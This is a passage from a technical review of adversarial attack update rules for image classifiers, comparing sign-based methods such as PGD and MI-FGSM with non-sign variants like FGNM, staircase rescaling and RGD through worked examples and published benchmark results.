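Later steps do use magnitudes, but they compare each entry's gradient only with its own earlier values. If an entry's gradient never changes, the ratio grows with the square root of the number of iterations, and tanh soon approaches 1. After ten iterations with ε = 16, the entry has moved 15.8 levels whether its gradient is 0.8 or 0.02. So on a linear loss, AI-FGTM ends almost exactly where a sign attack does.

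AI-FGTM differs from MI-FGSM on entries whose gradients keep changing sign. Suppose an entry's gradient alternates between equal positive and negative values while the L1 norm of the full gradient stays constant. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 moves the entry up by 1.6 levels every other iteration, for a total of 8 levels. AI-FGTM moves it by only 4.4 levels because v keeps growing while m does not. AI-FGTM therefore moves entries with inconsistent gradients less, which is closer to MultiGrad's selection by stability than to any rule based on the size of an entry's gradient.

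In an ablation, Zou and colleagues started from a sign attack with momentum, DI and TI, which changed an entry by 10.46 levels on average. Replacing the sign with tanh while keeping momentum lowered this to 9.14, and using Adam as well lowered it to 7.86. The average success rate against six defended models rose only slightly, from 82.0% to 82.4% with tanh and 83.1% with both. These results support using tanh to make the perturbation smaller at equal strength, but give little reason to think that it makes the attack stronger.

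### The same gradient under every rule

The next table gives the first step of each update for the example gradient. The capped column limits every entry to 1, as clipping would do in a one-step attack with α = ε.

| Update | Step | Cosine with gradient | Gain | Gain after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| FGNM_N | (1.78, 0.89, 0.22, −0.04) | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.18 |
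| FGNM_K, K = 3 | (2, 1, 0.25, −0.05) | 1.00 | 2.03 | 1.23 |
| Staircase, 4 levels | (1.75, 1.25, 0.75, −0.25) | 0.96 | 1.98 | 1.28 |
| Logarithmic, c = 2 | (1.52, 1.32, 0.84, −0.37) | 0.92 | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| tanh, first step | (0.89, 0.89, 0.89, −0.89) | 0.73 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Without the cap, the FGNM, staircase and logarithmic steps gain 36% to 53% more than the sign step because they move the first entry 1.5 to 2 times as far. With the cap, they all gain less than the sign step, as the optimality proof implies.

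The staircase and logarithmic steps lose only 2% to 3% under the cap because they still move the small entries a fair amount. FGNM_N loses 11% because it barely moves the last two entries.

The capped gains also apply to longer attacks if the gradient never changes. Ten iterations with α = ε/10 would then end at ε times the capped step for every update except tanh, which starts with a small step but soon makes up the difference.

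Four entries are too few to show what the rules do on a typical image, so the next table assumes a large gradient with Gaussian entries. It shows how far an entry moves, in multiples of α, depending on its size relative to the root mean square.

| Relative size of entry | Sign | FGNM_N | FGNM_K, K = 120,000 | Staircase, K = 64 | Logarithmic, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
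| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.37 | 1.92 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 6.73 | 1.98 | 1.72 |

For gradient entries up to half the root mean square, the staircase moves pixels about as far as FGNM_K does. For the largest entries, the staircase levels off just below 2α, while FGNM_K keeps rising. The logarithmic update lies between the staircase and the sign over most of the range. Comparisons between these methods therefore partly reflect how far each method moves the pixels with the largest entries, as well as how closely it follows the gradient.

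### Very large and very small entries

Changing one entry of the example shows how much the others depend on it. In the second column of the table below, the first entry is 100 times larger (80 instead of 0.8). In the third, the last entry is 10,000 times smaller (−0.000002 instead of −0.02).

| Update | First entry 100 times larger | Last entry 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| FGNM_N | (2.00, 0.01, 0.00, −0.00) | (1.78, 0.89, 0.22, −0.00) |
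| FGNM_K, K = 3 | (200, 1, 0.25, −0.05) | (2, 1, 0.25, −0.00) |
| Staircase, 4 levels | (1.75, 1.25, 0.75, −0.25) | (1.75, 1.25, 0.75, −0.25) |
| Logarithmic, c = 2 | (1.67, 0.96, 0.75, −0.52) | (1.36, 1.30, 1.17, −0.31) |

When a few gradient entries are extreme, FGNM_N hardly changes most of the image, because those entries account for most of the gradient's Euclidean length and so take most of the step. FGNM_K avoids this by setting the multiplier by rank. The pixels with extreme entries change much too far, but clipping limits that change, and the other pixels keep theirs. With a very small K, however, the multiplier would depend on the smallest gradient values in the image.

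The logarithmic update has the opposite weakness. The tiny last entry adds almost nothing to the loss, but its logarithm of about −19 lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. The first and third entries therefore move by similar amounts, 1.36 and 1.17, even though they differ by a factor of eight. In an image with hundreds of thousands of entries, a single tiny value would have no visible effect, but a large region with near-zero gradients could. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any implementation has to handle zero entries separately.

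Han and colleagues acknowledge that without the sign, even tiny numerical errors can make a big difference to the rescaled values. To address this, they average the gradient over several nearby images before rescaling it.

The staircase is the most stable of these updates in both tests because neither change affects the ranking. But it treats an entry slightly larger than its neighbours the same as one a hundred times larger.

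### Cost and settings

Han and colleagues say that the percentile calculation "sharply slows down" the staircase attack. Sorting S values takes on the order of S log S operations, while their formula takes on the order of S. Zhang and colleagues call the extra computation almost negligible compared with the forward and backward passes through the network.

The second view is more convincing for a single image. Sorting 268,203 values takes roughly five million comparisons, while one gradient computation in networks of this kind takes billions of operations. Han and colleagues report no timings. A program that recalculated all 64 percentiles separately, as a literal reading of the published algorithm suggests, could be slow, but one sort is enough. Their full attack also computes 13 gradients per iteration for the averaging, which takes far more computation than the sorting.

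FGNM_K also needs a sort, or a faster search for the K-th value. FGNM_N needs only the length of the gradient. AI-FGTM stores a second running sum, but Zou and colleagues measured no slowdown. With DI and TI, AI-FGTM took 170.6 seconds to make 1,000 adversarial examples on Inception-v3, and the sign version took 172.8 seconds.

The learned multiplier is the only update that takes a lot of computation. Yuan and colleagues trained the generators for it on CIFAR-10 for two to three hours on GTX 1080 Ti hardware, and the attacker needs at least two white-box models. The fixed version avoids this training, but the attacker has to search for γ.

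The updates also differ in how many settings they add to the sign attack. FGNM_N adds none. FGNM_K and the staircase each add K, the fixed multiplier replaces α with γ, and the logarithmic update adds c. Raising c lengthens the whole step. Han and colleagues chose c = 2 because larger values made the attack less reliable against adversarially trained models, an effect they attribute to clipping. AI-FGTM has five settings of its own.

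Some of these values depend on image size. In FGNM_K, K = 120,000 is a position in a sorted list of 268,203 values. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 entries, so the equivalent position would be about 1,370. The staircase's K is a number of groups, so it works at any image size with enough entries.

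## Raw gradient updates and the role of clipping

The simplest way to keep the gradient's magnitudes is to remove the sign operation from PGD and use a larger step size. In white-box attacks on adversarially trained models, this usually makes the attack weaker. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang and colleagues attribute much of this weakening to the clipping after every step and propose a raw gradient update that works around it.

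### What clipping throws away

Raw PGD is PGD without the sign. If δ is the perturbation so far and g the raw gradient at the current image, the next perturbation is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(\delta_t + \alpha g_t)$$

Like PGD, it starts each step from the clipped result of the last one. The method of Yang and colleagues, called RGD (raw gradient descent), instead accumulates the gradients in a hidden variable h that the attacker never clips:

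$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \alpha \nabla_x J(x + \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon(h_t), y)$$

The attacker clips only the copy of h that goes into the model, then clips h itself at the end to get the final perturbation. RGD has to store h but needs no extra gradient computations.

The table shows the value of one entry after each of four steps, with ε = α = 1, a start at zero, and gradients of 3, 3, −1 and −1. The last row is a variant that Yang and colleagues did not test, in which the hidden variable accumulates signs instead of raw gradients.

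| Update | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Raw PGD | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| RGD, hidden value | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| RGD, clipped value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signs in a hidden variable, clipped value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raw PGD ends at the same value as PGD. Clipping cuts the first two steps of 3 back to the limit, so two steps of −1 are enough to move the entry to the opposite limit. RGD keeps the excess in a hidden value, so the large early gradients outweigh the small later ones.

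This memory can also be a disadvantage. The example gives every update the same gradients, but in a real attack the later gradients come from an image where the entry is already at its limit. A gradient of −1 there indicates that the loss would rise if the entry moved back. If the gradient stayed at −1, RGD would not move the entry off the limit until the eighth step. This delay helps if the sign change is temporary, for instance because other pixels are still moving, but hurts if the best value lies inside the limit.

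Momentum also accumulates earlier gradients. When h starts at zero, it equals α times the sum of all the gradients so far. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 takes the sign of almost the same sum. If the gradient's L1 norm stays constant, MI-FGSM also keeps the example entry at 1 for all four steps. Yang and colleagues don't compare RGD with MI-FGSM or with the variant in the last row, so their results cannot separate the benefit of magnitudes from the benefit of accumulating earlier gradients.

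### Very large steps

From a start at zero, the first RGD step is clip(αg). As Roth and colleagues proved, this becomes ε·sign(g), the FGSM step, when α is very large. The later steps follow the same pattern:

$$\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\Big(\alpha \sum_{s=0}^{t} g_s\Big) \;\longrightarrow\; \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{s=0}^{t} g_s\Big) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

With a very large step size, RGD is therefore a sign attack on the sum of the gradients, while raw PGD goes to the corner given by the latest gradient alone.

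The code that Yang and colleagues released suggests an α of about 100 for RGD with pixel values between 0 and 1. At ε = 8/255, any pixel whose gradient exceeds roughly 0.0003 in magnitude reaches the limit in one step. In their main CIFAR-10 test, the first step put 34.5% of pixels at the limit, and the average change was a little under half of ε. The tuned attack's first step therefore still differed considerably from FGSM, and gradient magnitudes still affected how much most pixels changed.

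### The link to lazy projection

RGD closely resembles a known method of optimisation called dual averaging, or lazy projection. The method stores a running sum of gradients and computes each new point from that sum, not from the previous projected point. In its simplest form, under a per-pixel limit, the new perturbation is the solution of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \;\; \delta \cdot \sum_{s=0}^{t} g_s \;-\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

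Each entry can be solved for separately, and its solution is α times its gradient sum, clipped to ε. So RGD from a zero start with a constant step size is identical to this form of dual averaging. Yang and colleagues do not mention the connection.

Lazy projection has guarantees for concave functions, which have no separate local peaks. These guarantees are of the same order as those for ordinary projection, so they give no basis for predicting which method will do better. They also do not apply to a network's loss, which is not concave in its input. The link to lazy projection explains what RGD computes but gives no reason to expect a stronger attack.

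RGD works because it updates the hidden variable h using the gradient at the clipped image, as if the clipping were not there. Yang and colleagues say that the hidden variable turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one, but RGD does not follow the true gradient of the unconstrained loss J(x + clip(h), y). That loss does not change when an entry of h moves further beyond the limit, so its gradient with respect to that entry is zero. Ordinary gradient ascent on h would therefore leave the entry stuck there permanently.

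### Seven steps against one model

Yang and colleagues' main test used an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the CIFAR-10 test images and ε = 8/255. They tuned each attack's step size by grid search. They also used the starting point that made each attack stronger, which was a random point for PGD and zero for the two raw updates.

| Update | Robust accuracy after 1 step (%) | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | Pixels at the limit after 7 steps (%) |
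|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.51 | 46.74 | 43.84 | 43.19 | 86.9 |
| Raw PGD | 58.74 | 46.70 | 44.98 | 44.54 | 59.1 |
| RGD | 55.65 | 45.14 | 43.40 | 42.88 | 70.6 |

RGD finishes 0.31 points ahead of PGD, a difference of about 31 of the 10,000 test images. Its lead is close to ten points after one step, but PGD's random start accounts for an unknown part of that. By the later steps RGD is about one iteration ahead. It reaches 43.4% after five steps, while PGD takes six. The starting point hardly affects the final result, since PGD from zero gives 43.27% and RGD from a random point gives 42.91%.

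Starting from zero, the first steps of raw PGD and RGD differ only in size, which must explain the three-point gap after one step. Raw PGD's tuned α is smaller, probably because a large α makes entries with large gradients jump from one limit to the other whenever those gradients change sign. A small α, however, leaves entries with small gradients near zero. RGD's memory prevents most of the jumps, so it can use an α large enough to move the entries with small gradients too.

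### What Theorem 1 proves

Yang and colleagues explain the results differently. They prove a bound on the gain from one step, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, output weights w₁, first-layer weights w₂ and a squared-error loss. Writing Jₜ for the loss after t steps and taking absolute values entry by entry, the bound is

$$J_{t+1} - J_t \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\, |w_1^T|\,|w_2|\,|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \left(\sqrt{J_{t+1}} + \sqrt{J_t}\right)$$

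They conclude that a step raises the loss more if it changes the perturbation more, or if the loss was already high. They think PGD beats raw PGD because taking the sign moves more pixels to the perturbation limit.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gain, so it does not support this conclusion. Under the theorem, a tiny change cannot produce a large gain, but a large change may produce none. For example, a network with a single input and both weights equal to 1 has a loss of 2 when the input is 2 and the true value is 0. Raising the input by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.205. Lowering it by 1 is a change ten times as large, for which the theorem allows a gain of up to 1.5, but the loss falls by 1.5.

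The part about the previous loss disappears altogether with some algebra. The left side equals (√Jₜ₊₁ − √Jₜ)(√Jₜ₊₁ + √Jₜ), and dividing by the second factor leaves

$$\sqrt{J_{t+1}} - \sqrt{J_t} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\, |w_1^T|\,|w_2|\,|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t|$$

For this loss, √J is proportional to the size of the network's error. By the theorem, the weights therefore limit how fast the error can grow, whether the update is good or bad.

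The measurements also contradict the explanation. At each of the seven steps, RGD changes the perturbation less than PGD but gives lower robust accuracy. Raw PGD matches PGD's robust accuracy after three steps. Over the next four, it moves pixels further than PGD, by a total of 5.1 brightness levels on average compared with 4.0, yet lowers accuracy by 2.2 points compared with PGD's 3.6. Too little movement therefore doesn't explain why raw PGD falls behind in the later steps. It moves pixels a lot without raising the loss much, which is what one would expect if they were jumping back and forth.

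PGD has a milder form of the same problem. After one step from a uniform random start, 31.7% of pixels are at the limit, which implies a step size of about 0.63ε, or five brightness levels. At the seventh step, pixels still change by 0.8 levels on average, the same average as if one in six moved a full step. A sign attack with shrinking steps could settle better, but Yang and colleagues' seven-step comparison does not include one.

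### Other models and longer attacks

Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step test on 19 combinations of model and budget from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Robust accuracy was lower under RGD than under PGD in 17 of them and tied in the other two. The median difference was 0.33 points and the largest was 1.15. Yang and colleagues suggest that RGD helps more at larger budgets. Its average lead on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.15 points at ε = 8/255 to 0.45 at 16/255, but on ImageNet it is about 0.4 points at both 4/255 and 8/255.

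Raw PGD, which omits the sign, was weaker than PGD in 15 of the 19 cases, by up to 4.9 points, and slightly stronger in the other four, three of them on CIFAR-100. RGD was stronger than raw PGD in all 19, by up to 5.7 points. The hidden variable therefore makes a larger and more reliable difference than the choice between sign and magnitude. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* repeats the claim that RGD consistently outperforms PGD, but its evidence is these same experiments.

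The gap between PGD and RGD shrinks in longer attacks. When Yang and colleagues ran attacks of 5, 10 and 20 steps against the ResNet-18 at ε = 16/255, PGD became comparable to RGD in the later steps, while raw PGD improved little. They recommend RGD for attacks with few steps.

A harder test is Auto-PGD, a sign attack in AutoAttack that adds momentum and reduces its step size when the loss stops rising. Yang and colleagues replaced the first two of its 100 steps with RGD steps in 11 settings. The RGD version led by 0.6 to 3.0 points after those two steps, but by only 0 to 0.33 points after all 100, so a good sign attack makes up almost all of the early difference. Even the early lead may not come from magnitudes, because the RGD version starts at the clean image and ordinary Auto-PGD starts at a random point. A run with two sign steps from the clean image would have shown whether the starting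 point was responsible.

These white-box gains are small next to those that Yang and colleagues report for transfer.

### RGD in adversarial training

The largest white-box figures come from adversarial training. Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with PGD or RGD examples generated in 5 or 10 steps at ε = 8/255, and tested them all with a 10-step PGD attack. The figures are percentage accuracies.

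| Network and training steps | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust | RGD training, clean | RGD training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 5 | 84.41 | 29.32 | 76.35 | 44.67 |
| ResNet, 10 | 79.41 | 38.15 | 78.35 | 47.16 |
| WideResNet, 5 | 89.83 | 37.86 | 86.17 | 52.15 |
| WideResNet, 10 | 80.53 | 48.33 | 86.04 | 52.19 |
| Plain convolutional network, 5 | 86.85 | 26.00 | 82.72 | 42.76 |
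| Plain convolutional network, 10 | 82.10 | 41.35 | 82.63 | 43.03 |

The ResNet's 15-point gain is hard to reconcile with two attacks that differ by only a few tenths of a point, and the PGD baseline looks weak. In the attack experiments, three public CIFAR-10 models of the ResNet-18 class kept 43% to 57% accuracy under seven steps of PGD at the same budget. One of them, which Wong and colleagues trained on single-step examples, kept 47%. Golgooni and colleagues trained with only two PGD steps and got 48.4% under a stronger test.

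The table also suggests that the PGD-trained convolutional network was trained on weak examples. Going from 5 to 10 steps raises its robust accuracy by 15 points, whereas Golgooni and colleagues gained less than 2 points by going from 2 steps to 10. Its high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy are also what weak training examples usually produce. A PGD step size too small for five steps to use the whole budget would explain this. Yang and colleagues say they tuned the step sizes of all algorithms, but they do not list the ones used in training. With 10 steps, RGD's advantage falls to between 1.7 and 9 points.

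The WideResNet trained with 10 steps provides the strongest evidence for RGD because both clean and robust accuracy improve, so RGD can't simply be trading one for the other.

Ten steps of PGD are also not enough to confirm the ranking. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) warns that PGD may need thousands of iterations to measure robustness accurately. More steps of the same attack may not be enough either. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested five robust ImageNet models on 10,000 images. Robust accuracies measured with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss were 3.5 to 12.8 points higher than those measured with AutoAttack. If PGD overestimates robust accuracy by different amounts for RGD-trained and PGD-trained networks, the difference could remove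 or reverse the smaller gains in the table. ZeroGrad's lead over FGSM-RS almost vanished under AutoAttack, and Yang and colleagues do not report AutoAttack results for their trained networks.

### Adam and normalised gradients

Later white-box comparisons provide little evidence that keeping gradient magnitudes makes an attack stronger. Xie and colleagues compared sign updates with the Adam optimiser on six robust models, using eight combinations of loss and attack procedure and 100 iterations. Sign updates gave lower robust accuracy in all 48 cases, by 0.6 to 6.5 points. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the difference was 0.9 to 2.1 points.

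This test does not isolate the effect of the sign, because the Adam version also passed the perturbation through tanh to keep it within the limit. Tanh flattens as it approaches ±1, so entries change more slowly near the limit, where most entries of a strong perturbation lie. Adam is also not a raw gradient update because, as in AI-FGTM, it scales each entry by that entry's past gradients.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It did not include RGD. Its score measures how close an attack comes to the smallest successful perturbations that any of the attacks found, with 100 for a perfect match.

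Of the attacks tested, FMN is the closest to a raw gradient method. It divides the whole gradient by its Euclidean length, which keeps the ratios between entries, and shrinks its steps over time. The table compares FMN with three sign attacks under a per-pixel limit on five CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | No defence | Certified defence | Training for unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Training with extra data |
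|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 96.9 | 94.2 | 97.3 | 81.9 | 95.9 |
| I-FGSM | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 |
| Auto-PGD | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| FMN | 97.0 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 98.7 |

FMN narrowly beats all three sign attacks on the last model but does worse than Auto-PGD on the other four. On ImageNet it comes third overall, just ahead of I-FGSM. So a clipped update that keeps the gradient's ratios can compete with sign attacks when it has a good step schedule and about 1,000 steps, but these results don't show a general advantage. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the sign operation, because FMN searches directly for the smallest perturbation, while the sign attacks have to be repeated at several budgets.

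The choice of software library can matter more than any of this. On the undefended model, PGD scored between 77.4 and 96.9 depending on the library. Cinà and colleagues also note that nearly all the best attacks normalise the gradient in some way, and that none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

### Changing the step size instead of the sign

PGD's fixed step size is a weakness unrelated to gradient magnitudes. If the step size α never changes, an attack that returns to an image it has already visited will repeat the same moves from then on. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* uses this behaviour to end attacks early without weakening them. Even random variation in the step size may help. *WITCHcraft* (2020) gives each coordinate a random step size, chosen without regard to the size of its gradient, and reports better results than PGD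 with less computation. An improvement over fixed-step PGD is therefore weak evidence that an attack benefits from using magnitudes.

In recent work, Tao and colleagues treat the sign step for entry i as a raw gradient step of size α/|gᵢ|. This size grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero, which happens near a peak of the loss, where small steps would be better. They therefore require that the step size of each entry never increase. One rule that meets this requirement divides each entry's gradient by its largest magnitude so far. For the entry with gradients 3, 3, −1 and −1, this rule gives positions of 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.33.

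*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) starts from the same observation and replaces the current gradient's size with an accumulated one. This turns PGD into AdaGrad, an optimiser that divides each gradient entry by the square root of the sum of its squares so far. The same entry then goes to 1, 1, 0.77 and 0.55. Both rules clip after every step, as PGD does, but early large gradients still reduce the effect of later small ones. An attack can therefore retain information about magnitudes without RGD's unclipped variable. Unlike RGD, these rules scale each entry only by its own history, so they do not preserve the ratios between different pixels.

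## Transfer results by source, target and baseline

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared how well sign and raw gradient steps transfer, before anyone had proposed replacing the sign. It tested single steps of each kind on 100 ImageNet photographs, with five networks serving in turn as source and target. Both kinds of step had roughly the same average distortion, a root mean square change of about 23 brightness levels per entry.

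The raw gradient transferred better than its sign. Over the 20 pairs of different networks, the targets correctly classified 7% to 25% of the raw-gradient images, 17.6% on average, and accuracy was higher under the sign step. In a separate test from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, Liu and colleagues lengthened each step until it fooled both networks. The raw gradient fooled both on every image with an average distortion below 81 levels, while the sign needed up to 87.

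Larger perturbations tend to transfer better whatever their direction, so a fair comparison must fix some measure of size, and the result can depend on which measure is used. A sign step with an average distortion of 23 moves almost every entry by 23 levels. If gradient entries are Gaussian, a raw gradient step with the same average distortion moves about a third of entries by more than 23 levels and one in twenty by more than 46. Matching average distortion limits Euclidean length, and under that limit the raw gradient is the best step on the source model to a linear approximation. The later papers match the maximum change instead and let the average distortion differ.

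Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks are close to orthogonal. Zhang and colleagues measured a 37.8% rise in cosine with the target's gradient for the staircase, so that rise probably started from a small value. A small cosine can still matter, because a random direction in a 299 by 299 colour image typically has a cosine of only about 0.002 with the gradient.

### Attacks with and without momentum

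Momentum affects the gain from dropping the sign more than anything else these papers varied. In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, the ranked multiplier FGNM_K adds an average of 18.7 points to I-FGSM on normally trained targets, but only 3.3 to MI-FGSM, which uses momentum. The equal-length version, FGNM_N, adds 9.8 points to I-FGSM but averages 1.2 points less than the sign update when both use momentum.

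The table gives average transfer success in per cent, calculated from the published results, so differences between averages can be off by 0.1 percentage points from those in the paper. Each average covers four source models, with ε = 16 and ten iterations.

| Attack | Normally trained targets, sign | Normally trained targets, FGNM_K | Adversarially trained targets, sign | Adversarially trained targets, FGNM_K |
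|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 46.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| SI | 52.0 | 72.6 | 21.5 | 41.3 |
| DI + SI | 79.3 | 88.1 | 35.3 | 57.3 |
| DI + TI + SI | 67.0 | 78.7 | 55.1 | 65.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 56.6 | 60.0 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| DI + TI + SI with momentum | 73.4 | 77.7 | 68.6 | 69.6 |

SI and MI-FGSM have similar success rates with the sign, yet FGNM_K adds about 21 points to SI and 3 to MI-FGSM on normally trained targets. The difference therefore can't be explained by a stronger baseline leaving less room for improvement. SI averages gradients within one iteration, while MI-FGSM's momentum adds them up across iterations. This suggests that much of the gain comes from entries whose gradients change sign from one iteration to the next, which momentum already handles.

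Cheng and colleagues attribute the small gains with momentum to clipping, which affects 15% of entries by the tenth iteration of FGNM_N with momentum. Clipping is probably not the whole reason, because FGNM_K with momentum also gains little, with only 7.6% of entries clipped.

Adding momentum to plain I-FGSM helps more than dropping the sign, since MI-FGSM beats I-FGSM with FGNM_K by ten points on normally trained targets. When DI, TI and SI are combined, the better change depends on the target. Dropping the sign without adding momentum gives 78.7% on normally trained targets, compared with 73.4% for keeping the sign and adding momentum. On adversarially trained targets, keeping the sign and adding momentum does better, with 68.6% compared with 65.2%.

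Combining DI and SI with FGNM_K gives the highest average on normally trained targets, 88.1%. Cheng and colleagues did not test DI and SI with momentum and the sign, which would probably be the strongest baseline.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with the staircase in untargeted attacks. It raises the average success rate, over four sources and eight targets each, from 24.1% to 33.2% for I-FGSM and from 42.8% to 55.9% for SI, but only from 45.0% to 46.8% for MI-FGSM. The MI-FGSM gain is about 18 of the 1,000 images per target.

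*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* reports that its logarithmic rescaling, without the sampling step, raises I-FGSM's success rate from 21.7% to 31.4% on transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. Added to a strong attack that combines momentum, DI, TI and SI, it raises the success rate on the same pair only from 83.3% to 86.2%.

Even that smaller gain is uncertain. Han and colleagues report what appears to be the same combined sign attack in two places, with different results. Over all source and target pairs, the rescaled attack leads one set of sign results by 2.5 points on normally trained targets and 3.3 on adversarially trained ones, but leads the other set by 1.1 and 1.4. DI transforms images at random, so some variation between runs is normal, but the difference between these two sets is as large as the gain.

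The tanh results also fit this pattern, since Zou and colleagues gained 0.4 points by replacing the sign in an attack that already used momentum.

Yuan and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, scaling the raw gradient by a fixed or learned multiplier gives higher success rates than existing attacks, both white-box and in transfer. They also claim that it needs fewer steps and smaller perturbations. If so, larger perturbations alone cannot explain the gain. The learned multiplier is a less direct test of removing the sign operation, because it is trained with a second classifier, which gives the attacker information about transfer that an ordinary sign attack lacks.

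### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks, which need one particular wrong class, are much harder, and the gains from non-sign updates are larger in proportion.

Zhang and colleagues attacked three networks at once and tested the images on a fourth, with ε = 16 and 20 iterations. The table shows average success on the held-out network. PI, the patch-wise attack, takes larger steps and moves any excess over the limit to neighbouring pixels.

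| Attack | Sign | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| DI | 10.5 | 21.4 |
| DI with momentum | 20.4 | 26.2 |
| PI | 14.4 | 19.8 |
| PI + TI + DI | 37.4 | 41.3 |

The staircase doubles DI's success rate but hardly changes MI-FGSM's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that update directions vary too little under plain momentum for the staircase to help. This would explain why the staircase still adds 5.8 points when momentum is combined with DI, which adds variety, but they did not test the explanation separately.

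Adding momentum to DI gives 20.4%, almost as much as adding the staircase instead. Adding both does better than adding either alone, so their benefits overlap only partly.

Cheng and colleagues ran nearly the same test, and their sign version of DI also averages 10.5%. FGNM_N raises this to 19.0% and FGNM_K to 29.6%. Because the baselines agree closely, the comparison with the staircase's 21.4% is more reliable than most comparisons between papers. FGNM_K moves the largest entries furthest, which seems to help here. None of the baselines in this test used momentum.

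The strongest evidence for non-sign updates comes from targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks. Cheng and colleagues attacked five networks at once and measured average success on three held-out ones. With DI and TI, the sign update succeeded 2.9% of the time and FGNM_K 17.1%. Adding momentum raised the sign update's success rate to 6.0% but cut FGNM_K's to 7.1%. Zhang and colleagues attacked eight networks at once and got 12.1% with the sign update and 29.6% with the staircase update. Adding momentum raised the sign result to 14.4% and lowered the staircase result to 25.0%.

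In both papers, the non-sign attack without momentum beats the sign attack with momentum, by 11 and 15 points, so momentum cannot explain these gains. But the gains are smaller over a much stronger baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the sign attack reaches 52.7% with an improved version of PI, combined with TI and DI, and replacing the sign with the staircase adds only four points.

Targeted attacks, unlike untargeted ones, often fail even on the source models. The sign version of DI and TI fooled the combined eight-network source on 56.1% of images, and the staircase version fooled it on 77.5%. In Zhang and colleagues' targeted white-box attacks on three adversarially trained networks with denoising layers, the staircase raised I-FGSM's success rate from 10.1% to 19.9%. So at least some of the staircase's transfer gain comes from reaching the chosen class on the source more often,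 and the perturbations that reach it may not transfer any better than the sign version's. The sign attacks used 20 steps of 0.8 levels, which may be too few or too small for this task.

The gain grows with the perturbation limit. The next table shows results for the attack with DI and TI, using eight source networks and an adversarially trained Inception-v3 as the target.

| ε | Sign | Staircase | Gain in points |
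|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 18.6 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 13.4 | 29.9 | 16.5 |

We would expect this from the optimality proof, since the sign update is harder to beat when the loss is close to linear over the allowed range. But success near zero also leaves little room for a gain in points. In relative terms, the gain is largest at the smaller limits, where success roughly triples or quadruples.

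### Different source models

The choice of source model changes the gains much less than momentum does. Without momentum, FGNM_K's gain on normally trained targets ranges from 15 points with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source to 22 with ResNet-152. With momentum, the gain ranges from about 1 to 6 points, with the same sources at each end. The staircase's gains do not follow this order. It improves I-FGSM by 8 to 10 points with every source, and its gain on SI is smallest with ResNet-152.

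The tests of Zhang and colleagues give only weak evidence that the staircase helps more when the target resembles the source, as it might if similar models have similar gradient magnitudes. With ResNet-152 as the source, the staircase raises I-FGSM's success rate by 13.5 points on ResNet-101, which has almost the same design, and by 12.5 points on Inception-v3, which has a different one. The gain on ResNet-101 removes a larger share of the remaining failures, because I-FGSM's success rate there is already 67.3%, compared with 31.3% on Inception-v3.

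None of these papers tested untargeted transfer from an adversarially trained source. Its gradients might behave differently, because adversarial training tends to make them sparser.

### Normally and adversarially trained targets

Whether FGNM_K helps more against normally or adversarially trained targets depends on the baseline attack. With I-FGSM, it gains 19 points on normally trained targets and 9 on adversarially trained ones. With DI and SI, it gains 9 and 22 points respectively. The sign version of the DI and SI attack already fools normally trained targets 79% of the time, which leaves less to gain, but it fools adversarially trained ones only 35% of the time.

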